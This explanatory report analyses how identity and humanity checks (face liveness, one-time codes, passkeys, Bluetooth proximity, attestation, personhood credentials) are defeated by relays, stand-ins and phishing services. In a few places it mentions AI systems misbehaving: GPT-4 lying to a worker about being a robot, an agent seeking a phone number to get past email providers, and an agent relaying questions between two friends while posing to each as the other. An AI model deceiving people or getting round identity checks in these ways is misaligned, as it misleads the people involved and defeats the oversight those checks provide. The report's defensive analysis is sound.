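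NIST's 2025 guidelines for US federal services set several requirements for remote identity checks:

- Face matching may wrongly reject at most one genuine applicant in 100.
- Fewer than 7% of attempts with any one kind of fake may succeed against the whole system.
- The service must look for virtual cameras, device emulators and phones with altered system software, and must analyse the images for signs of forgery.
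- The service must have "reasonable assurance" that the face belongs to the applicant and not to somebody else.

If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, the maximum the limit allows, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 52% of the time, so the service also has to limit attempts. The last requirement comes closest to addressing a relay, but it has no specified error rate. NIST also recommends authenticating the camera or device, which helps to show where the video came from but not who arranged for the person to appear in it.

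The main test results on genuine users come from Howard and colleagues, one of whom works for the US Department of Homeland Security. In September 2024 they photographed 634 paid volunteers with three models of phone and ran the images through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users, and the researchers considered up to 3% acceptable.

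| Conditions | Average share of genuine users rejected | Median share rejected | Systems below 3% on all three phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guiding the user | 4% | 0% | 7 of 9 |
| Office-level light, automatic capture | 8% | 2% | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, staff guiding the user | 14% | 4% | 1 of 9 |

The averages hide large differences between products. One system rejected nobody in office light but 66% of users in low light on one phone. Another rejected 44% on one phone even in good light. The study measured only how often systems rejected genuine users, so a system with a low rejection rate may still be easy to fool.

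A stand-in is a live person, so a liveness check should reject them only as often as it rejects genuine users. In office light, the average system would accept a live stand-in about 96% of the time. If face matching then wrongly rejected one person in 100, as NIST allows, a stand-in with their own identity card would pass both checks about 95% of the time. NIST's limit requires systems to accept fakes less than 7% of the time. Stricter checks on fakes make using a real person more attractive by comparison.

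NIST lets a service compare each new face with all the faces it has stored, to find people who have already enrolled under another name. This can catch a stand-in who lends their face to many identities at one service, but not someone who opens a single account in their own name, as most of the people in the police cases did. NIST requires a person to review each apparent duplicate before the service turns anyone away, since twins can trigger a false match.

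### Telling the person what the check is for

A deceived stand-in might refuse if the screen explained what the check would do. NIST requires a service to give explicit notice of its purpose when it collects personal information, and to get informed consent before it uses a face scan. It advises against assuming that applicants understand why the service wants their data, and against relying on a link to a long legal document. These rules mainly concern privacy, so a notice meant to interrupt a job scam would have to be more concrete. It could state that the person is opening a bank account in their own name, that the account will stay open, and that no employer needs it.

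The fraudster can explain the notice away before the victim sees it. The fact-checking group Mimikama describes a fake supervisor who told victims that they were opening only a "demo account" and must never say they were app testers. A victim who believes this will read an accurate warning as part of the demonstration and will give a false answer if a bank employee asks why he is opening the account.

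NIST lists this kind of deception as a separate threat, with a fake employer as the example. It recommends training staff to notice signs of coercion or distress, but a job applicant who expects a routine test may show neither. It also recommends offering identity checks in person, which makes the fraud harder to disguise because a victim who walks into a bank branch is more likely to realise that he is opening an account.

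The notice also has to reach the person whose face the service scans. A criminal who starts the application sees the opening screens, so an explanation there does not help the victim. The service should repeat the purpose beside the camera image. This would still not deter a paid stand-in, who already knows that the account is for someone else.

Sending a message after the check avoids some of these problems. NIST requires services to notify the applicant at a validated postal address or phone number, with email allowed only at the lowest assurance level. The message must name the service, give the date and explain how to dispute the enrolment. A victim who expected the account to disappear may learn from the message that it still exists. The account may already be in use by then, so the message protects the victim better if the bank restricts large transfers in the meantime.

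New rules in Vietnam require household businesses and very small firms to use face recognition and a one-time code for any transfer above 10 million dong ($380) and once their daily total passes 20 million. An absent stand-in would have to return, or the gang would have to forge the face, for each of these transfers. These limits slow laundering more than they stop it. At 20 million dong a day each, the 2025 gang's thousand accounts could have moved a trillion dong in 50 days without a face check.

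Singapore restricts people who lend their accounts to scammers. Under a framework described in the Singapore Police Force's *Six persons arrested and 13 persons investigated* (2025), people who help scammers may lose access to online banking, cash machines and card payments. The authorities can also stop them from using Singpass, the national digital identity, to open new accounts. These restrictions work only because the lender's identity claim was true. They make the work riskier for a paid stand-in, who could lose their own banking access for a small commission. A person who believed they were applying for a job would face the same loss without having accepted the risk, unless the police can tell the two apart. The police say that they adjust the restrictions to the risk each person poses and take basic financial needs into account.

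## Relaying passwords, one-time codes and other knowledge challenges

A password or code can be relayed without its owner present, whereas a stand-in must return to the camera for every face check. In a knowledge challenge, the verifier accepts any value that matches the one it expects. The match doesn't show who obtained the value, or on which page or telephone line the owner first disclosed it.

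NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its current guideline SP 800-63B-4, explains that no typed code resists phishing, in which a false website or message gets people to hand over their login details. Typing a code by hand doesn't tie it to one session, so an impostor who receives it can pass it to the real service and get in. NIST calls a method phishing-resistant only if it keeps valid answers from an impostor without relying on the user's vigilance, so one-time codes don't qualify.

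### The victim as an honest prover

The victim of real-time phishing is in the same position as Alice in the restaurant. She wants to log in to her bank and gives the answers it asks for, but a fake page collects them, and the attacker enters them on the real site while they are still valid. This is mafia fraud, because the customer and the bank are both honest.

*Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026), a paper on password login protocols, concludes that asking for a code or an approval adds no security when the user is already trying to log in, because that user "will gladly help the adversary authenticate." The request might alarm someone who had not just entered a password, but this user expects it.

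*How 1-Time Passcodes Became a Corporate Liability* (Krebs, 2022) describes a campaign that began in mid-June 2022. Employees of staffing firms received text messages about a change to their work schedule, with a link to an imitation of their employer's login page. The page asked for a password and then a one-time code, and immediately forwarded both to the attackers, who used them to log in as the employee on the real site.

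Phishing can harm the victim more than the restaurant fraud harmed Alice, because a password is itself the secret and the attacker can reuse it, whereas Alice's secret never left her card. One relayed code can also give the attacker a month of access if the site keeps visitors logged in that long. The paper on login protocols notes that an attacker may be able to have the site remember the device, so that later logins need no code.

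Of the four claims, only humanity is fully true. Presence is false, and so is consent, because the customer agreed only to her own login. Identity is true of the person who supplied the answer but false of the person now logged in. The bank would receive the same code if she had given it to a shopping agent she wanted to act for her, so it can't use the code to tell a thief from an assistant.

### What the attacker needs, and for how long

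The table compares the common kinds of secret. The limits of two and ten minutes are the longest that NIST allows US federal services, and other services set their own.

| Secret | What a relay needs from the victim | How long the answer stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Secret question | The answer, once, if the attacker can't look it up | Often for life |
| Password | Typing it once in the wrong place | Until someone changes it |
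| Code sent by text | Reading or typing the code while the attacker's login is open | One use, within 10 minutes |
| Code from an app | The same | One use, about 2 minutes plus a small allowance |
| Push approval | A tap, or a tap and a number | One use, within 10 minutes |
| Agreed code word | Saying it once to the wrong person | Until the group changes it |

Secret questions are the weakest of these, because an attacker may be able to answer them without the victim. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, a companion to the previous edition of the guideline, explains that NIST withdrew them as a login method because the answers are often "private but not secret." Relatives and old friends know a person's school or pet's name, and people give the same answers on many sites. Services also often had to store the answers in readable form, since a user who registered "Central High" may later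 type "Central High School." The current guideline doesn't list such questions among its login methods, and it forbids services from prompting users for them when they choose a password.

NIST now requires passwords to have at least 15 characters when they are the only check and at least eight when there is another. Length makes a password harder to guess, but it doesn't help if the owner types it into a fake page.

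A six-digit code has a million possible values, and NIST lets a service accept no more than 100 wrong attempts in a row, so a guesser has at best a one in 10,000 chance. This limit doesn't stop a relay attack, because the relayed code is correct on the first attempt.

NIST restricts the use of one-time codes sent over the telephone network. A service that uses them must offer an alternative, warn users about the risks and plan for the method becoming unacceptable. It should also check for signs such as a recent change of SIM card, since anyone who takes over the number receives the codes. Moving to an authenticator app removes this risk and gives an attacker less time to use a code, but the user still reads the code off a screen and types it in, so it can still be relayed. NIST also lets a service warn a user when somebody presents a code that has already been used. In a relay, the service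 may receive the code only once, from the attacker, in which case it has no reuse to warn about.

A push approval is a message on the user's phone that asks whether they are logging in. NIST no longer accepts the version in which the user only compares two numbers and taps to approve, because attackers had sent people repeated requests until someone approved one to make them stop. The user must now carry a secret from one device to the other. Picking it from a short list doesn't count, because a random pick from three numbers is right a third of the time. This stops approvals made out of annoyance. It gives less protection to a customer on a fake login page, who believes the login is her own and so has reason to copy the number. NIST doesn't classify the method as phishing-resistant.

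Only the cryptographic methods in the guideline can qualify. A passkey, for example, signs for one website's name, so a fake site gets nothing it can use.

### What crime reports show

Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) describes the takedown of Tycoon 2FA, a service that captured passwords and codes in real time for thousands of criminals. By mid-2025 it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, including more than 30 million blocked emails in a single month. Most of the phishing that Microsoft blocked by then was therefore designed to handle a second login check. Microsoft links the service to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023. It also captured session tokens, which keep a visitor logged in, so an intruder's access didn't end when the code expired.

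In March 2026 Microsoft seized 330 of the service's web domains under a court order, and police in six countries took part in the operation. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that the service survived.

In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,300 phishing kits, ready-made packages for building false websites, dating from 2020 to 2023. Many kits sent stolen data to an automated account on the messaging service Telegram, and the kits' code contained the keys to these accounts. The researchers queried the accounts every three hours for 101 days and received 8,635 messages, which contained 509 pairs of usernames and passwords for financial institutions and large companies, 370 credit cards and 425 verification codes that had been sent by text.

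The messages prove that people typed live codes into fake pages, but not that a phisher used any of the codes in time. If a kit only forwards a message, someone has to notice it and act on it within minutes. The count also misses kits that sent their data by email.

Other services phoned the victims. The website OTP.Agency rented out a bot that called bank customers and tricked them into disclosing their codes. According to The Record, a news site on cybercrime, Britain's National Crime Agency seized the site and arrested three men in March 2021. Hello Rayo's *Three men sentenced for running a website enabling criminals to defraud victims* (2025) gives the agency's totals of 3,000 subscribers, 12,500 people targeted and more than 65,000 calls. 5KBW's *Cyber criminals sentenced at Snaresbrook* (2025), from the chambers of the prosecuting barrister, puts the calls at over 66,000. Both figures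 work out to about five calls per person targeted. These totals don't measure how many people gave up a code.

The basic package cost £30 a week. A better one let subscribers write the bot's script. Infosecurity Magazine's *British Vishing-as-a-Service Trio Sentenced* gives its price as £380 a month, while The Record gives £380 a week. In January 2025 the owner received two years and eight months in prison, and the other two men received community orders. One successful call could pay for many weeks of the service. SunLive's *Fraudsters use one-time passcode to steal $4800* (2026) reports that one person in New Zealand lost that amount, and includes advice to treat a one-time code like a PIN. The advice is sound, but it depends on the user's vigilance, and NIST says a phishing-resistant method must not.

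The loss totals reported for two larger prosecutions do not separate relayed codes from other stolen details. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who created 'one-stop shop for phishing' jailed* describes LabHost, which rented out imitations of bank, government and shop websites. It enabled the fraud of at least a million victims in 91 countries, with losses of at least £100 million, and its creator was sentenced to eight and a half years. In November 2026 a US court sentenced a Scottish man to six years for his part in a group that sent phishing texts to employees of at least a dozen companies and stole more than $11.6 million in virtual currency from individuals, according to the US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison* (2026).

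Some suppliers can provide codes without getting them from a victim. In September 2026, police in Mumbai arrested three people over an alleged network that supplied WhatsApp accounts to investment fraudsters abroad, and seized 669 SIM cards and 100 handsets, according to Apraj's *Mumbai Cyber Crime* (2026). Whoever holds the SIM card can receive the code, so passing the check shows control of a phone number but little about who will use the account. Mythos 5 was looking for a phone number of this sort when email providers turned it away.

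### What controlled studies have measured

Crime reports rarely count the people who refuse a scammer's request, but experiments can. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of the research, cites a 2017 experiment by Siadati and colleagues on persuading people to forward their verification codes. The attempts succeeded half of the time against Google's text-message codes. Siadati and colleagues suggested that providers use location data to spot suspicious requests and that messages show more clearly who sent them. The experiment is nine years old and tested one company's codes, so the 50% may not hold today. It does suggest that a simple request can work without a clever caller.

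Researchers have a harder time establishing whether AI callers and chatbots do better, because they can't ethically collect people's real bank codes. Their studies measure related outcomes instead.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 participants. Each talked to one of 12 chatbots, built by combining four sets of instructions with three language models, so each chatbot had about 42 participants. The title states the conclusion. The trial studied personal information, not passwords or codes, so it is more relevant to secret questions, whose answers are personal facts, than to one-time codes.

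*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a system that makes scam phone calls by itself ("vishing" is phishing by voice). Volunteers playing a company's staff answered its calls without knowing that the callers were software. The researchers gave them a mixture of public and sensitive company information and divided them into four groups, each given more warning than the last about telling secrets to strangers. Comparing the groups can show whether warnings help, but the volunteers had nothing to lose by revealing a company's invented secrets, so real employees guarding their own accounts may well be more careful.

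*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tests only whether listeners can distinguish synthetic voices from human ones in the opening seconds of scam calls. The clips contained no requests for personal or financial details. A listener who recognises a synthetic voice might still comply, since many banks make legitimate automated calls. OTP.Agency's customers also bought a bot to obtain one-time codes by phone years before synthetic voices were realistic.

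*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, cites work by Fang and colleagues in which voice agents carried out common frauds, including logging in to a bank account and completing the second identity check. It also cites a click rate of up to 46.67% for phishing emails written by agents. A click is only the first step in a phishing attack, and an agent's ability to complete a fraud doesn't show how many customers would go along with it. The most likely change since 2021 is that an AI caller can answer a victim's unexpected questions, which a bot reading a fixed script can't do.

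### Code words against cloned voices

Software can also imitate a particular person's voice. NIST doesn't allow services to identify users by voice, and families and firms face the same problem when a caller who sounds like a daughter asks for money or one who sounds like a director orders an urgent payment. Some therefore agree on a code word, which stops an attacker who has only a cloned voice.

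A code word is a spoken password, so it works only until someone outside the group hears it. If a mother says the word first to check that her daughter recognises it, an impostor can simply agree and will then know the word. The caller should therefore be the one to say it, and the group should choose a new word after each use. Like a one-time code, the word can still be relayed. An impostor who contacts the real daughter while pretending to be her mother may get the current word from her and repeat it to the mother on the other line.

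Hanging up and calling the daughter on a number the family already knows is a better check because it doesn't depend on what the caller knows. A person listening between two calls can't answer the new call. The check can still fail if someone has taken over her number.

### Questions meant to unmask a model

People who suspect they are talking to software often test it with a question. The TaskRabbit worker asked GPT-4 directly whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 lied. Less direct questions try to exploit a difference between people and language models, but an agent can get past each kind by relaying it to a different helper.

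Questions about recent events rely on a model's training text ending at some date. An agent with a browser can look up the news, and a model without a browser can ask a second model that has one. People who haven't read the news that day also fail these questions.

An odd instruction, such as a request to drop the subject and answer in rhyme, works as a test only if a program is more likely than a person to comply. It can expose a carelessly built bot, but a better one may refuse as a person would, and an operator can pass any message that looks like a test to a second model or an employee. Some people will also play along, so compliance doesn't prove that the respondent is a machine.

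A made-up example shows how much a helper weakens such questions. Suppose that 95% of people and 20% of bots pass a question, and that half of the visitors are bots. A visitor who passes is then human with probability 95 / (95 + 20), or about 83%. Now suppose that half of the bots can forward the question to a person who passes 95% of the time. Bots then pass 57.5% of the time overall, and the probability falls to 95 / (95 + 57.5), or about 62%. If every bot has a helper, the probability is 50%, the same as before the question.

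Questions about private shared memories are harder to answer with hired help, because neither a second model nor a paid stranger knows what two friends ate on a trip ten years ago. But such memories are private in NIST's sense without being secret. They may be recorded in emails or photographs, so an agent with access to its user's mailbox might answer correctly while the user is away. The chatbot trial also suggests that people can be led to tell such things to software.

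If the memory is recorded nowhere, only the friend can supply the answer. A program can get it by talking to both friends at once and posing to each as the other, as in Conway's example of the two grandmasters. It can put one friend's question to the other and return a true answer, so neither would hear anything false about the trip.

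## Defences that tie an answer to a session, a device and a place

A relay works only if the answer is still valid after the solver sends it to the attacker. A verifier can therefore defeat a relay without finding the solver, by accepting an answer only from the place where it issued the challenge. This is called binding. Its strength depends on what the verifier ties the answer to, because a description of a browser is easier to imitate than a secret key that never leaves a chip.

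### Tying a token to the visitor who earned it

CAPTCHA farms can sell finished tokens because a provider checks that a token is genuine and recent, but not whether the visitor who presents it is the one who earned it. Paul and colleagues built ThermoCAPTCHA to add that check. It also replaces the puzzle with a picture from a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light:

1. When the visitor submits a form, the page takes one thermal image and adds the time and a fresh random number.
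2. The page signs the result and sends it to the CAPTCHA server.
3. The server rejects altered images, repeated random numbers and anything older than two minutes. A small image-recognition model then decides whether the image shows a person.
4. The server issues an encrypted token that contains an identifier for the session, a fingerprint of the device and an expiry time.
5. The website sends the token back to the server, which compares it with its record of the session. A token from another device or network fails.

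The researchers collected 286 thermal images from 26 volunteers and used 176 of them for training. In the main test, the model classified 116 of 120 images correctly (96.7%). The researchers chose the training images at random, not by person, so most people in the test images had probably also appeared in training, which makes the task easier. The model rejected a heated mannequin, printed photographs and 80 images of pets, hot cups and other objects.

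In a test of resistance to farms, one device earned 1,600 tokens, and a second device with a different session and network address tried to use each one once. The server accepted none. It makes the same comparison every time, so 1,600 failures are not much stronger evidence than a few. The experiment also covered only relays that forward a finished token.

A traceable token doesn't stop a farm that returns only the worker's answer, as farms did with distorted text, because the provider issues the token to the customer's own session, where it is valid. If providers adopted traceable tokens, farms would have to return to forwarding the challenge itself, and the lag that revealed remote players in the game CAPTCHAs would again help detect relays. ThermoCAPTCHA has no puzzle to forward, but the signature on its image shows only that nobody altered the image in transit, not where the camera was.

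If the design works as intended, it supports the claims of humanity and presence, because a warm human body has to be in front of the device that holds the session. It deliberately avoids establishing identity, since thermal images are too coarse to recognise people reliably, and it doesn't establish consent.

The main obstacle is that few people own a thermal camera. The cheapest phone attachment the researchers found costs $38. At the 2021 price, a bulk attacker could buy about 12,700 reCAPTCHA answers for that amount. Visitors without a camera get an ordinary CAPTCHA instead, and a bot could get one too by reporting that it has no camera. As long as a site offers this alternative, the traceable token adds little protection.

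Fifty volunteers compared ThermoCAPTCHA with reCAPTCHA v2. The 30 with normal vision needed 95 attempts to pass 90 thermal tests and 109 attempts to pass 90 reCAPTCHAs. They took an average of 6.6 seconds on the thermal test and 13.3 seconds on reCAPTCHA. This comparison of times favours ThermoCAPTCHA, because the researchers timed reCAPTCHA from when the challenge appeared but timed their own test only from when the page sent the image. The other 20 participants, whom the paper calls visually challenged, took the tests with and without their glasses, so their results are weak evidence of how blind visitors would perform.

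### Tying a login to one website

A passkey ties a login to a website with a secret key instead of a fingerprint. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind passkeys, describes two stages. When a user registers, an authenticator creates a pair of keys for that website. An authenticator may be a phone, a computer or a security key, which is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. It keeps the private key, and the website stores the public one. A later login runs as follows:

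1. The website sends a fresh random challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the authenticator, along with the domain of the page that is asking. The browser takes the domain from its own secure connection, not from anything written on the page.
3. The authenticator looks for a key that belongs to that domain and asks the user to approve with a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN.
4. The authenticator signs the challenge together with the domain and a record of the kind of approval it received.
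5. The website checks the signature with the stored public key and logs the user in.

Suppose a customer of bank.example follows a link to an imitation at bank-login.example. The attacker's software opens the real site and forwards its challenge. The customer's browser identifies the requesting site as bank-login.example, and the authenticator has no key for that domain, so it cannot sign the challenge. Even if she had created a passkey at the false site, the real bank would reject its signature because it would name the false domain.

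Alice's card in the restaurant lacked this protection because its answers didn't specify which shop they were meant for. A passkey's signature includes its intended recipient, and the customer doesn't have to notice anything odd about the page, so passkeys meet NIST's condition for phishing resistance.

The binding covers a site's whole domain, so a passkey for example.com also works at login.example.com. Level 3 of the standard, which W3C published in August 2026, lets one passkey cover at least five related domains, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. This helps companies that use a different domain in each country, but the protection then depends on their keeping control of all those domains.

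A passkey mainly secures the identity claim by showing that whoever approved the login could use the account's key. W3C distinguishes two kinds of approval. A test of user presence, typically a touch, gives only a yes or no. User verification, such as a fingerprint or PIN, is meant to tell users apart, but it may not identify one person because several people can register fingerprints on the same device or know the same PIN.

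The approval is also evidence that a person was present, since someone had to act at the authenticator during the login. It shows that the person agreed to log in somewhere, and the signature ties the login to a particular site. It does not show that a site's new visitors are human, because a bot can also create a passkey when opening an account. Requiring a passkey would therefore not have kept Claude Mythos 5 from registering at PyPI.

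Tying an answer to a session or device doesn't stop an account owner who willingly sells access, because the seller can log in and hand over the session, lend the phone or register the buyer's device. Many consumer passkeys also synchronise across their owner's devices, so they aren't tied to one device. Employers who want a stricter binding can give staff security keys whose passkeys never leave the hardware.

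Passkeys leave a gap even when the account owner is honest. People lose phones and use computers that don't support passkeys, so many sites keep a password and a text-message code as an alternative, which an attacker can also choose. If 90% of a bank's customers normally log in with passkeys but every account still accepts a code, none of the accounts is protected from a relayed code. Removing the alternative closes the gap but locks out customers who have lost their only device, unless the bank offers a safe way to recover the account.

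The other gap comes after login. The standard's example ends with the server setting an ordinary cookie, so anyone who steals the cookie doesn't need the passkey. A site could extend the binding to the whole session by requiring the browser to keep proving that it holds a key stored on the same device. A copied cookie then wouldn't work on another device.

### Tying a login to a phone nearby

A user can log in on a computer with a passkey stored on a phone. In Google's example, the passkey is on an Android phone and the user visits the site in Safari on a Mac. Safari shows a QR code, the user scans it and unlocks the phone, and the phone sends back a signature that works once. The two devices use Bluetooth to check that they are close to each other.

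In *Is the BLE advertisement message really necessary?*, a thread on a forum for passkey developers, Zhao (2023) asked why the Bluetooth step was needed, since scanning the code seemed to prove that the phone was next to the screen and the domain check seemed to stop fake websites.

According to the replies, neither is enough, because a QR code is only a picture that anyone can copy to a page anywhere in the world. An attacker could start a login on the real site and show its code on a false one. The victim's browser would only display the picture, so it would have no domain to check, and the attacker's browser would be on the right domain. The phone would correctly name the real site when it asked for approval, but the victim would be approving the attacker's login. This is a form of mafia fraud in which the QR code is the forwarded message.

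Bluetooth ties the phone to the computer that started the login. FIDO Alliance's *Proximity Exchange Protocol* (2026), a draft from the industry body that develops passkey standards, describes the exchange:

1. The QR code gives the phone a fresh public key and a random secret.
2. After scanning it, the phone broadcasts a short encrypted Bluetooth message, which only a computer with that secret can read. It contains another random number.
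3. The computer has to prove that it received this number, or the phone will not continue.
4. The two devices set up an encrypted connection, over which the phone sends the signature.

The connection can run through a server on the internet. The Bluetooth message only shows that the devices are near each other and carries no login data. The QR code is one way to deliver the secret, but Meta's Quest headset sends the same information to an app on the user's phone instead (Meta, 2026).

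Unlike distance bounding, the scheme doesn't measure how long the signal takes. The phone can confirm that the computer received the message, but can't calculate an upper limit on the distance between them. The FIDO Alliance draft acknowledges that an attacker who controls a Bluetooth radio near the victim could still succeed. In the same way, relays defeated keyless cars that relied on radio contact as proof of closeness. The restaurant fraud would also meet the requirement for a radio near the victim, since Bob's terminal was a few centimetres from Alice's card.

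The check is still useful because it makes remote phishing much harder to carry out in bulk. A criminal who sends a million messages from another country can't put a radio beside each recipient, though someone who targets one executive might be able to sit in the same café.

On 25 July 2025 the security company Expel withdrew a report, published eight days earlier, that an attacker had used cross-device login from far away to get past a passkey. In *An important update (and apology) on our PoisonSeed blog* (2025), Expel said the evidence did not support the finding. According to the correction quoted in The Hacker News' *PoisonSeed Attack Turns Out to Be Not a FIDO Bypass After All* (2025), the evidence showed that the attacker had stolen a username and password, passed the password check and sent the user a QR code. iTnews' *"PoisonSeed" attack does not bypass hardware MFA* classified the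 incident as a downgrade, in which an attacker steers the login towards a weaker method. That would make it an instance of the fallback problem, not a failure of the Bluetooth check.

The standard is changing, but the changes do not add distance bounding. *PXP* (Delitz, 2026), an article from the login software company Corbado, describes a version published in February 2026 that lets the phone send its data directly over Bluetooth instead of through a server. The July draft, which is not yet a finished standard, also lets users start the exchange by tapping the devices together. It mentions ultra-wideband radio only as a possible way to carry data, and it leaves the proximity check unchanged.

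People whose computers have no working Bluetooth, or whose employers have turned it off, can't use this kind of login. Corbado, which sells tools for finding login problems, reports that in the first quarter of 2026 users completed 60% to 78% of cross-device logins on Windows and 66% to 86% on macOS. Bluetooth is only one of the causes of failure it lists, along with the phone being unavailable and the user not knowing how the QR code worked. Even so, a site that relied on this method alone would turn away a noticeable share of its customers.

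The check can also exclude an agent that has its user's permission. If the agent runs a browser in a data centre, the user could scan the login's QR code from a chat window at home, but the phone's Bluetooth message would never reach the data centre. The login would fail for the same reason it fails for a phisher, whose browser is also far from the phone. An agent running on the user's own laptop, beside the phone, passes the check.

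### Tying a request to genuine hardware

A website may want to know that a request comes from a real device without knowing whose it is. A passkey signature alone doesn't prove this, because W3C's standard allows authenticators made entirely of software. The standard also defines simulated authenticators for testing websites, which can report a user's approval when no person has touched anything. Attestation addresses this problem. The manufacturer stores a signing key and a certificate in the hardware, which the device can use to prove who made it.

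*Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs* (Meunier, 2021) proposed replacing the puzzle with attestation. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from automated traffic. The figure in the title assumes that 4.6 billion internet users each spend 32 seconds solving a CAPTCHA every ten days, a total of about 470 years per day.

In the proposed test, which Cloudflare calls Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood, the visitor clicks a button, plugs in a security key or taps it against a phone, and touches it. The key signs Cloudflare's challenge, and Cloudflare follows the chain of certificates back to a manufacturer it trusts. The process takes about five seconds and at most three clicks, and blind visitors don't have to interpret a picture.

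To protect privacy, manufacturers are supposed to give the same attestation key to a batch of at least 100,000 devices, so Cloudflare learns the manufacturer and batch but not which device answered. Some manufacturers had not met this requirement. Cloudflare's *Introducing Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Private Web Attestation with Cross/Multi-Vendor Hardware* (2021) proposed hiding the manufacturer too. A device would use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove that its manufacturer is on the trusted list.

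Meunier raised the objection that a drinking bird, a toy that repeatedly dips its beak, could press the touch sensor. He replied that the hardware's signing speed would keep the bird slower than professional CAPTCHA-solving services, and that Cloudflare's other defences would remain in place.

If a machine took the full five seconds for each attestation, one security key would produce 17,280 passes a day. That many reCAPTCHA answers would cost about $52 at the 2021 farm price, so a $50 key would pay for itself in a day. The privacy protection makes this harder to stop, because a site that blocked the abused key by its attestation would also block at least 99,999 other devices in its batch. The site would have to rely on other signals, such as the network address.

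Attestation therefore supports none of the four claims directly. It shows that a certain kind of device was present in the session, and a touch suggests that something pressed it. A device that requires a fingerprint gives better evidence that a person pressed it, since a toy can't supply a registered fingerprint. Cloudflare added support for such hardware in August 2021. But the fingerprint may belong to a paid helper, and the device checks it internally, so the site's operator doesn't learn whose it is.

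The scheme also depends on people owning compatible hardware. At first it accepted only three brands of security key, and Cloudflare tested it only in English-speaking regions. It still exists in some form. Cloudflare's *Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood*, a documentation page updated in August 2026, describes it as a way for visitors to prove that they are human with a hardware key, although the key's signature cannot prove that.

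Meunier describes a related approach, Privacy Pass, a standard that Cloudflare helped to develop. A visitor solves one challenge and later presents proof of having passed instead of solving another. This helped users of virtual private networks, who face more CAPTCHAs because sites distrust their shared addresses.

Privacy Pass tokens are meant to reveal as little as possible about who earned them, so that sites can't track visitors across the web, but ThermoCAPTCHA's traceable tokens record that information. If one solved puzzle yields ten later passes and nothing ties them to a session, an attacker's cost per pass falls from 0.34 cents to 0.034 cents. A provider can limit the damage by issuing fewer passes per puzzle or making each pass valid for only one website, but then visitors have to solve puzzles more often.

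### An agent on the right device

These bindings check where an answer comes from. An AI agent that runs in its user's own browser meets the conditions without a relay, because the session is the right one, the browser is on the genuine website, the phone is nearby and the hardware is genuine. The user may also be sitting at the screen but paying attention to another window.

A person may still have to approve the login, but the approval doesn't show who made the request. W3C says that consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, and that a touch is a common way of indicating it. *Breaching Security Keys* (2025) tested how well people distinguish one request from another, using an attack in which a login to one service gains approval for a login to a different, possibly more sensitive one. Participants approved about 95.55% of these attacks when a misleading overlay was on the screen.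 Binding the answer to a website did not help, because the signature was valid for the service it named, although the user had meant to log in to another.

An agent following a malicious instruction from a web page, or one that has misunderstood its task, could exploit the same weakness. Its user expects occasional login prompts because the agent is working, and has little reason to question one more.

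A site can limit what an agent can do with one touch by asking for a new approval before each sensitive action, such as a payment, instead of only at login. But frequent prompts may wear people down, as repeated push approvals did.

Some authenticators have their own screen, which malicious software on the computer can't draw over. In the thread that Zhao started, one participant gave the example of hardware wallets, which are small devices for storing cryptocurrency keys and can display the domain that a login is for. The participant added that a malicious browser could still wait until the user meant to log in to that site. If the screen shows only the domain, the user also can't see whether the agent is about to buy one ticket or forty.

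## Proof of personhood and the person who lends it

Tying an answer to a session, a website or a device doesn't limit how many accounts one person can open, because someone with a thousand phones can pass a thousand such checks. Proof of personhood is meant to set that limit with a credential showing that its holder is a real and usually unique person, without revealing who they are. Slashdot's 1999 poll would have needed this credential to stop people from voting repeatedly, as well as a CAPTCHA to block bots.

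### One credential per person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, a paper led by researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft, set two requirements. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential and takes steps against its theft or transfer. The holder can also use the credential on many websites without anyone being able to link the visits, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. A typical system would work as follows:

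1. The person enrols with an issuer, such as a government, using evidence that depends on an offline event. A passport would do, because its owner once had to apply for it in person. The issuer checks that it hasn't enrolled this person before.
2. When a website asks for proof, the person's device sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential. It adds a pseudonym that stays the same on that site and differs on every other.
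3. The site counts the accounts under that pseudonym and refuses any above its limit. If the holder breaks the rules, the site blocks the pseudonym, and the holder can't return under a new one.

The website receives no information except that one enrolled person is behind the account. Unlike a CAPTCHA, the check doesn't depend on a puzzle that is hard for software. Adler and colleagues based it on two things they believed AI systems could not do in 2024: pass as a person offline and forge strong cryptography.

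### Systems in use in 2026

The best-known system is World ID, from World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People enrol at an Orb, a sphere that photographs the face and irises to confirm that they are human and have not enrolled before. World counts about 18 million verified people (Porcelli, *Clear Human Web*, 2026). In October 2026 it opened its app to downloads in more than 150 countries, but people must still visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

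World ID for Zoom became generally available to Zoom's business customers in the same month, and World offered to put Orbs in their offices. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, points out that some of the first financial firms set to try it had also bought the project's WLD token, themselves or through their cryptocurrency arms. Their interest is therefore weak evidence of demand from ordinary employers.

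EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds a state-issued credential that is unique to each person within that state. According to a European Commission paper quoted by Porcelli, possessing one would be enough to indicate a human user, as long as a rate limit prevents reuse.

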